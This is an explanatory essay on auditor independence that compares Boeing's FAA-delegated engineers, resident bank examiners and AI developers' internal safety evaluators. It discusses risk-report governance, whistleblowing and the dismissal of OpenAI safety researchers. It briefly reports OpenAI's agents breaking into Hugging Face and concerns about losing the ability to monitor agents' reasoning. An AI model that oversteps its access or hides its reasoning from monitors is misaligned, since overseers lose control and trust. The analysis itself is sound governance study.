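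Boeing also made MCAS more powerful in 2016 and did not repeat several tests it had run before the change. In June of that year, Boeing engineers foresaw some of the problems that later led to the first crash. They asked what would happen if the sensor gave a wrong reading, and whether pilots could cope if the software kept activating. Their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or addressed them inadequately. The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

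The committee found several cases in which delegated employees knew about important safety matters and did not tell the FAA. No rule required them to, and they had instead tried to raise the matters inside Boeing, with people responsible for the aircraft's cost and schedule. The committee concluded that delegated employees could not act independently of the company, and that a fuller FAA review might have prevented the crashes.

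The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the Transportation Department and the agencies within it, examined the certification too. Its 2021 report found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process left the FAA with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. FAA guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an existing aircraft model. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing struggled to balance oversight with their own certification work.

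Years earlier, the FAA had found that delegated employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 required the unit's two most senior people not to "advocate" for the company. In February 2017, a month before the MAX was certified, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move resources from early oversight to later audits. They argued that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a profit-making company always to make correct findings against its own interest.

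The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, for instance over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56 per cent said outside influence on the agency was too strong and affected safety. Keeping an approval within the FAA would therefore not always have made it independent of Boeing.

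### Surveys of the delegated employees

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its delegated employees about "undue pressure", and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 80 per cent of those had perceived it in more than one situation. Their comments blamed heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion between their role for the FAA and their role as Boeing's experts.

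Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised to the committee that 97 per cent understood how to report undue pressure. But 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing and the FAA asked similar questions in later surveys. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* compares Boeing's 2019 and 2022 surveys. American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight* describes a much smaller FAA survey from 2021.

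| Year | Who ran the survey | Respondents | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40% or 44% | 37% |
| 2021 | FAA | 32 of about 1,400 | 35% described an environment that did not support independence | Not given |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 | 14% | 24% |

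Aviation Week gives the 2019 figure as 40.1 per cent, while a Seattle Times article on AviationPros, *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, gives 44 per cent. Either way, the fall by 2022 is large. Some of it may be due to the change of surveyor and the new questions, which the FAA had helped to write. The 2022 survey also recorded each person's location and job function, which may have made some employees less frank.

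Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, said that about 20 per cent of employees in most large multinational companies fear retaliation for speaking out, so Boeing's 24 per cent was not much worse. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called it "a terrible result". Dostert's judgement seems more appropriate, because the Boeing employees surveyed approve aircraft for the government, unlike most employees of a multinational.

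None of the surveys shows how often pressure changed a decision, since someone who felt pressed to approve a test may have refused. The surveys could also miss influence that engineers don't notice. The experiments on sincere bias suggest that an engineer may come to see her managers' schedule as reasonable, and she would then report no pressure.

### Repairs since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new delegated employee a company selects, which restores some of the control it gave up in 2005. The Act also makes it illegal for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large passenger aircraft to interfere with a delegated employee's work for the FAA. The FAA must also assign these employees advisers from its own staff, so they can bypass their managers. Tom Galantowicz, who led Boeing's ODA,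 told Aviation Week that every member now had at least one direct contact at the agency.

That addresses the failure the House committee found, but an adviser helps only if people are willing to call. In August 2021 the FAA wrote to Boeing that its culture appeared to hinder members of the unit from "communicating openly" with the agency. The letter drew on the survey in the table, which covered 32 employees, so the 35 per cent represents about 11 people. The sample was small, but the complaints resembled those in Boeing's own larger surveys. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five and asked for better protection against interference.

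The Act also required an expert panel, which reported to the FAA in February 2024. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing employees, including those with authority delegated by the FAA, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

Boeing had by then reorganised the unit, and the panel credited this with reducing opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing's Safety Culture* (2024) reports that Boeing's management could still influence delegated employees' salaries and their ranking for furloughs, or temporary layoffs. An engineer who refused an approval therefore had no assurance that it wouldn't count against her in the next round of furloughs.

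Two months later, the engineers' union SPEEA (2024) alleged that Boeing managers had retaliated against two delegated employees who had insisted that the company re-examine earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787 in light of new FAA advice. One of the employees had left the company. Boeing said that its investigation had found no retaliation. The union had to file a labour complaint to try to see Boeing's report, so the public could not judge who was right.

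The FAA was also slow to deal with complaints. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the agency's processes were not effective. Gilbert (2024) reports in *DOT IG* that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed its handling of allegations of undue pressure. FAA managers had started expanding the functions delegated to Boeing without knowing that the agency was investigating such allegations. A delegated employee who had risked her career to complain might have seen Boeing gain more authority before anyone resolved her case.

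Fines have been small. In one earlier case, the FAA alleged that staff in two of Boeing's ODA units had reported to unapproved managers between 2017 and 2019, and that managers outside the ODA had pressured or interfered with unit members. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing settled this and a second case for $1.21 million, and that the 2020 Act allows larger penalties.

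In September 2025 the FAA proposed a larger fine of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including some connected with the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a delegated employee, who had found that a 737 MAX did not comply, to sign it off anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

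Encouragingly, the delegated employee reached the right finding and the FAA learned about the pressure. But someone still thought the pressure was worth trying five years after the first crash, which is discouraging. The FAA said it had used its maximum statutory authority, but the proposed fines are a weak deterrent because they come to much less than the price of one aircraft, and Boeing's gross profit was nearly $20 billion in 2018.

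A regulator can also take back work it has delegated. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and its own inspectors issued them instead. It later restored part of this authority. According to the FAA (2025), Boeing and the agency were to issue certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025. The agency had also renewed Boeing's wider authorisation that summer for three years, so Boeing still had delegated authority at the start of 2026, but under closer supervision.

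Alternating weeks between Boeing's employees and the FAA's inspectors could show whether the employees are more lenient. If the inspectors reject many more aircraft, someone should ask why, as researchers did with state and federal bank examiners. But the comparison would mean little if Boeing could hold doubtful aircraft back until its employees' weeks.

### The defence of delegation

Regulators in other countries also delegate approvals, and for the same reason. A few engineers at a manufacturer may be the only people who fully understand a new system, and an agency paying government salaries would struggle to hire enough others like them. Without delegation, the FAA might approve aircraft much more slowly, or have junior staff review documents they could not properly judge.

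Supporters can also point out that American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when they operated more than 10 million flights a year and delegation was widespread. The House committee says this record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. The record would be hard to explain if most delegated approvals were careless, but it does not prove that delegation is safe, since better pilots, engines and air traffic control also prevent accidents.

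An agency that delegates work still needs staff to supervise the people who do it. Unions told Congress's auditors in 2015 that the FAA already had too few inspectors and engineers for this. The same year, the inspector general found that the agency had no sound way to work out how many it needed, and that its oversight often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety risks. If the FAA delegates because it is short of experts, it may also fail to notice when a delegated employee approves something she shouldn't.

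The best case is therefore for limited delegation. The FAA's own inspectors issued Boeing's airworthiness certificates for years, so the agency can evidently do some of the tasks itself. When it returned part of this work to Boeing in 2025, it said its inspectors could then spend more time watching production. That is a reasonable trade if the inspectors find more problems on the factory floor. The case for keeping the decision at the FAA is much stronger for a new flight control system, even if Boeing's engineers have to explain the system to the agency first.

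### Examiners who work inside banks

American regulators keep teams of examiners at very large banks throughout the year because an annual visit would miss too much. The two main regulators that do this are the Federal Reserve, through regional branches such as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators with these examiners.

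A resident team has desks in the bank's building, attends meetings, asks for documents and interviews staff. Some members monitor the whole bank, while specialists examine a subject such as lending or legal compliance. They report their findings to their own agency, which rates the bank and can order it to fix problems. The bank cannot refuse them entry, cut their pay or dismiss them. Formally, this makes them much more independent than a delegated employee.

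The New York Fed's supervision of banks did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to review why its supervisors had not done more. Beim and his colleagues interviewed staff and described an institution that was too deferential to the banks and discouraged disagreement among its own employees. Examiners worried about contradicting their bosses, and the search for consensus tended to weaken or delay their conclusions. One employee said that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in", meaning that examiners began to adopt the bank's point of view.

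Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire examiners who were willing to speak up, and encourage them to do so. The review was an internal document that became public only when a commission on the causes of the crisis released it. Its evidence came from interviews held after the crisis, when people may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. The interviews also could not establish how many warnings examiners had softened. Still, Dudley had commissioned the review of his own institution, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as an outsider's attack.

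### The Segarra dispute

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. One deal that troubled her was the sale of the energy company El Paso, which Goldman had advised while owning a large stake in the buyer.

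Segarra says that her superiors pressed her to change her conclusion and that the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for her performance, not for anything she had found. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. Part of the dispute was over whether a weak set of policies counted as a policy at all, and experienced examiners could honestly disagree about that.

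Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In one discussion, about a transaction that a senior examiner considered legal but dubious, a colleague wanted to reassure Goldman that the examiners' questions were not a criticism. Bankers volunteer many of the problems that examiners hear about, so examiners have a reason not to make them defensive. The recordings support the claim that some examiners were deferential, although Segarra chose what to record, and they don't establish why the New York Fed dismissed her.

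She sued in 2013 under a federal law that protects people who report possible violations of laws or regulations by banks. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, holding that Segarra's finding concerned the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing compliance risks, which did not have the force of law. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether her finding was correct or whether her superiors had punished her for it.

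The ruling matters for auditors in general because many of their most important findings are judgements about whether safeguards are good enough. An examiner who reported a forged document would have had a clearer claim to protection than one who reported that a bank was managing its conflicts badly.

### Safeguards against capture

Regulators had rules against capture before Segarra's recordings appeared. They rotate the heads of resident teams, usually after no more than five years. A senior examiner who has led a bank's supervision may not work for that bank for one year after leaving the agency. The Federal Reserve extended this rule to more of its senior staff in 2016, but most members of a resident team can still accept a job at the bank immediately.

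The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, reviewed safeguards at the Federal Reserve in 2017, the OCC in 2019 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 2020. It found that the agencies had policies to protect examiners' independence but needed to apply, document or check them better. Documentation is a modest remedy, but it would have helped in Segarra's case. If an examiner writes down her finding before her superiors discuss it, and they must record their reasons for changing it, a later reviewer can see who changed what, though the reviewer still has to decide whether the change was justified.

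Rotation has drawbacks too. A new team leader may need a year or more to understand a bank with thousands of subsidiaries, and until then the bank's managers will know more than she does. Rotation also addresses only familiarity with the bank, so examiners who are afraid to disagree with their own superiors will be just as afraid after moving to another bank.

### The company's employee and the regulator's

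Beim found that many bank examiners were not outspoken, even though the banks they examined didn't control their pay. Segarra accuses her own employer, not Goldman, of punishing her. An auditor's willingness to speak up therefore depends on more than whether the audited company controls her pay. Working for an outside employer protects her from that company, but the outside employer can still punish her.

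All four of the failures described at the start of this reference appear in the Boeing case, though the evidence for some is stronger:

- *Risks untested.* Boeing ran several tests only on the earlier, weaker version of MCAS, and the FAA did not analyse the software in detail until after the first crash.
- *Lenient judgement.* The flawed safety assessments are consistent with it, but they could also be honest mistakes. The surveys of undue pressure do not link it to any particular approval.
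- *Findings not reported.* This has the best evidence. Delegated employees raised safety matters inside Boeing that did not reach the FAA.
- *Findings ignored.* Boeing staff largely dismissed the engineers' concerns about MCAS, and FAA managers overrode their own experts on other systems.

In the banking case, the Beim review provides evidence that examiners judged leniently and withheld or softened findings. By Segarra's account, her superiors also suppressed a finding she had reported, but by the New York Fed's, they disagreed with a poorly performing examiner, as superiors should be able to do. Her dispute doesn't suggest a lack of access, since she had enough to reach a firm conclusion within months.

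The remedies therefore differ. Boeing's delegated employees needed a direct way to report to the FAA, a duty to use it, and protection from the company that decided their pay and layoffs. The New York Fed's examiners already worked for the regulator, but they needed a way to record a dissenting opinion without their immediate superiors' agreement, and someone outside that chain of command to read it.

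Investigators examined both arrangements because a disaster had happened, which limits what anyone can infer from these cases. Investigators who start with a crash work backwards to the warnings, and give much less attention to the thousands of concerns that engineers raised, discussed and correctly dismissed. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and most large engineering projects would probably look alarming to someone searching that many pages for the causes of a known disaster.

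The cases also cannot show how often insiders fail, because nobody counts the crashes prevented when a delegated employee refused to sign, or the bank failures prevented when an examiner quietly persuaded a bank to sell some bad loans. They cannot show what would have happened under another arrangement either. After the first crash, the FAA had a chance to judge MCAS itself, and its draft review found that Boeing had complied with FAA regulations. The agency's engineers might also have approved the software in 2017 if the decision had been theirs.

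The committee investigated only Boeing's unit, so it could not compare Boeing with other manufacturers. If 39 per cent of delegated employees elsewhere also reported undue pressure, the problem would lie mainly in delegation itself, whereas if hardly any did, it would lie mainly in how Boeing treated its own.

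## AI developers' own evaluation staff

Unlike Boeing's delegated employees, engineers who test AI models for their employer do not answer to a regulator. They give their results to the company, which decides what to do about them. Developers' safety policies describe in some detail which risks these staff must assess, but contain much less about who may assess them.

### Who writes and approves Anthropic's risk reports

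Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets out four steps for a risk report:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
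3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors.

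The board therefore normally hears about a report after the chief executive has approved it. But if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

Sending the internal criticism to the board is a good feature because a manager then cannot quietly leave an engineer's objection out of the summary. At least 200 employees also receive the full report and can object if the public version is misleading. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

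Internal review still misses mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". This was probably an honest slip, but none of the colleagues who reviewed the draft had corrected it. METR also found that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

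The assessments are also becoming harder. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). If AI evaluators resemble the forensic experts in the earlier experiment, their interests will affect their conclusions more as the tests become less decisive.

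Anthropic's staff publish some unflattering findings. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second lapse is more serious, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic itself judged that both lapses posed minimal risk.

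The policy is much stricter about outside reviewers. An organisation that reviews a risk report, the people who conduct the review and anyone above them in that organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The policy has no corresponding rule for the employees who write the report. It does not limit their shares, require recusal or give them a reporting line that avoids the people who decide on release. An engineer could assess a filter she built, while living with the manager whose launch depends on it, without breaching the policy. Anthropic may have other internal rules that would stop her, but a reader of the risk report cannot check.

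No employee could meet the policy's standard of independence for outsiders, which is a good reason to have outside reviewers. But the policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. Otherwise, Anthropic has promised only to work towards having outside reviews.

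### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides whether to release a model, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework also leave approval to bodies inside the company.

The leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rotate, serving one-year terms. A spokesperson told Obsolete that this balances continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Bank examiners also rotate, but they get their next post from the regulator, while the outgoing head of OpenAI's group depends for hers on the executives she has been advising.

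OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks. The company moved the team's first head to other work in 2024, and his successor stepped down in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. According to CTech, OpenAI divided the team's duties among existing groups in August 2026, assigning cybersecurity and biological risks to different ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said this would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts Preparedness as the third safety team OpenAI has dismantled, after one on controlling superhuman AI and one on readiness for general AI.

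Brockman's argument has some merit, because testers who work alongside the people building a model can get problems fixed before release. But putting them on the same team makes it more likely that a tester's manager is also responsible for meeting the release date. Testers on a separate team can at least disagree with the builders as a group.

Several senior people also left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former head of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group. They may have left for different reasons, and their departures don't show that anyone pressed them to soften a finding. But an evaluator who wants to take an unwelcome result past her own manager needs to know a senior person who will listen, and the people in senior roles at OpenAI kept changing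 that year.

### Reporting a breach of Anthropic's policy

An Anthropic employee who believes the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) can use a dedicated reporting procedure. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, analysed the December 2025 version, which let employees report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), at that time Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the RSO's behaviour. Board members could also use the procedure, and apparently so could research partners and evaluation organisations. It covered only breaches of the RSP, and separate policies that were not public dealt with other misconduct.

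Anthropic introduced a new version internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. According to Anthropic, it added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could matter because an engineer who is unsure whether a skipped test broke the policy may be willing to ask about it long before she would accuse anyone.

The RSP now sets minimum requirements for the procedure. Employees must have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. A company's president may also be one of its directors, so Anthropic could comply by continuing to send these reports to its president. Requiring a director from outside management as a recipient would prevent this.

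It is less clear who investigates. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct what it finds and document the result, but the RSP does not name an independent investigator, and the RSO's duties include "receiving and addressing" reports. The RSO also approves model releases and decides how to interpret the policy. Suppose the engineer reports that the company released a model without a test the policy required. The RSO approved that release, so the report arguably concerns his conduct and should go to a board member. But he could also read it as a complaint about the testing team and handle it himself. The engineer can avoid this by choosing another recipient if she anticipates the problem before reporting.

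The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It hears sooner only if the company has substantiated a report and found that it involves a material safety risk, so someone in the company has to agree with the engineer before her report gets urgent attention. The quarterly update is still useful because directors can ask why a complaint was dismissed, but three months is a long time when developers release models so often.

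The procedure also requires a rule that can be broken. Since its rewrite in February 2026, the RSP has relied more on public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Missing one of these goals is not a breach if the company admits it. An employee who thinks the company is following its policy, but that the policy is too weak, has no violation to report. She can still raise the matter with colleagues or in public. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

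### Should evaluators own shares?

Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers rests on the principle that nobody should lose money by finding a model unsafe. That principle seems to apply to the company's own staff too. The practical objection is that shares are a large part of pay at AI companies, so if safety staff could not have them, good people would move to teams that build models or never take up safety work. Brundage and colleagues relax their rule on outside auditors' shares for a similar reason.

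The engineer's shares could give her a financial reason to favour either release or delay, depending on the risk of an accident. Suppose her shares are worth $2 million and a delay would lower their price by 1 per cent, losing her $20,000. If releasing the model carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would halve the price, her expected loss from release is $10,000, so she is better off financially if the model is released. If the chance of an accident were 3 per cent, the expected loss would be $30,000 and she would be better off with a delay.

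Share ownership therefore makes staff care about disasters, but only about the part of a disaster that the company pays for. If an accident harmed many people outside the company and lowered the share price by only 10 per cent, her expected loss from a 3 per cent chance of it would be $6,000, and release would again be better for her financially. An employee who expects to sell her shares when the company goes public next spring also bears the whole cost of a delay and perhaps none of the cost of an accident next summer.

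Shares can also affect what people say after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up his equity to be free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Few people would do the same, and those who keep their shares may avoid criticising the company.

*Divestment*, or selling the shares, is the most obvious remedy and the hardest to carry out. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company allows it, and they cannot sell shares they have not yet earned. If their pay includes new shares each year, the conflict of interest returns each year, so a one-off sale achieves little unless the company also changes how it pays them.

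Fixed pay would stop an evaluation engineer's wealth from rising and falling with each release. If she earns $300,000 in salary and $300,000 in shares, the company could instead pay her $600,000 in cash. This answers much of the objection about low pay, because the two packages are worth the same on the day of the offer. She would lose the chance of a very large gain, so the company might need to add a premium. It would also have to keep release dates out of decisions about her bonus and promotion, or the conflict of interest would return. She would still depend on the company for her job.

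Recusal works badly for share ownership, because if everyone on the evaluation team owns shares, everyone has to withdraw. It is much better suited to a tie that only one or two people have, such as having built the safeguard under test. An AI developer could easily adopt a recusal rule for such ties.

The company should give fixed pay to the few people who interpret test results and write the conclusions of a risk report. Staff who only count the results could keep their shares, because bias is less of a danger in counting than in interpreting. A company of this size could afford the change, but it would not remove the conflict of interest at the top. At Anthropic, the chief executive has a final say on whether the assessment is adequate, and no one expects him to give up his stake in the company.

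### Proposals for an internal audit team

An internal audit team would check the evaluation staff and their managers from inside the company. Schuett (2024) was among the first to argue that AI developers should have one. As Gomez and colleagues summarise his case, internal auditors could examine risks in how the organisation works, which tests of a model do not reveal. He also warned that audits could slow down releases, that auditors would need rare technical skills, and that independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

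Gomez and colleagues turn the idea into a set of design choices, starting with scope. They compare audits at different levels by how quickly their results go out of date, how much they cost, and how much they delay releases.

| What the auditors examine | Examples | How fast results go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous abilities; whether filters work | Fast | High | High |
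| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or override a release; how concerns reach the top | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All of these together | Whether the board's picture matches the technical risk | Slowly | High | Medium |

Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but developers already give them the most attention, using both their own staff and outside testers. Governance audits cost less and cover what the engineer most needs someone to check. Without repeating her tests, a governance auditor would find out whether her results reached the people who approved the release, whether anyone had asked her to change them, and whether someone had overridden a rule that should have stopped the launch.

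The best audit frequency also depends on the level being audited. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases. They suggest combining schedules. A company might audit its governance once a year, its access controls every six months, and its filters whenever a new model is due. A short unscheduled review would make sense after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

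Some see advantages in an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can read everything, while each specialist sees only what the task requires. Auditors may need organisation charts, policies, internal reports, interviews and incident records, and for some questions the code and logs. The company can protect the most sensitive material by granting access in tiers, limiting how long and how much auditors can read, or letting them inspect it in a closed environment from which they cannot copy anything. These restrictions reduce leaks, but each also gives the company a way to slow an audit it dislikes. The head of audit should be able to report such delays to the board.

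The reporting line would follow the profession's usual pattern, in which the head of audit proposes a plan based on the company's main risks and the board approves it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are already expected to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The code doesn't specify who does the work, so an internal audit team would be one way to comply.

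Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) provides for regular internal reviews of how the company carries out the policy, and for an outside review about once a year. The outside review checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so a careful risk assessment would pass even if its conclusions were badly mistaken.

No AI developer has publicly tested the full proposal, so the best evidence about it comes from other industries. The researchers who build models are the people best able to audit them, and most would want to go back to building. An AI developer would therefore be tempted to rotate staff through internal audit, a practice that Christ and colleagues linked to less reliable accounts. A permanent head of audit, and a cooling-off period before anyone audits a former team, would reduce the problem. Schuett's worry about founders is harder to address, because reporting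 directly to the board gives auditors little protection if the founders control the board.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the same incident from outside.

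The fullest account, The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins with a disagreement about how AI models reason. Many current models write out intermediate steps, which safety researchers read for signs of misbehaviour. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, on OpenAI's messaging system and the encrypted app Signal, because METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack.

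On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

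The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. They describe different spoken reasons.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
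| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak believes the real reason he was fired was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. He had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

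OpenAI rejects this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement of 9 October. In it, OpenAI's research leaders say that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but did not publish details. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which makes it harder to tell what Wang did wrong.

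Both accounts fit most of the known facts. A company that suspects a leak has good reason to be alarmed when employees' messages to the suspected recipient have disappeared. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is also plausible. The messages that could have shown whether he was right about their content no longer exist.

Nobody has publicly established who gave The Information its story. Greenblatt denies that he did, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. It is also unclear which information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, whether it kept other employees who had used Signal in the same way, and whether the people who decided on the dismissals were the ones the three had criticised. Evidence on the last two points would help most in determining whether the three were dismissed over security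 or in reprisal. Balesni has since said that part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Employees and the company evidently have different ideas of what counts as confidential, which is a problem even if OpenAI was right in every case.

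Korbak and Balesni both say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni also says they worry about searches of their personal phones. These are second-hand accounts from people in a dispute with the company, and there is no survey of OpenAI's staff like those of Boeing's delegated employees. But the fear would be reasonable, because an engineer who sees a colleague lose his job after talking to an auditor, and can't find out which part of the conversation broke the rules, will probably say less to auditors herself.

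The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. The three researchers consider the terms far weaker than what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Legal protection

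California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some evaluation staff since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

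The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A procedure like Anthropic's is therefore no longer purely voluntary, though Anthropic's procedure also covers breaches of company policy that the law does not cover.

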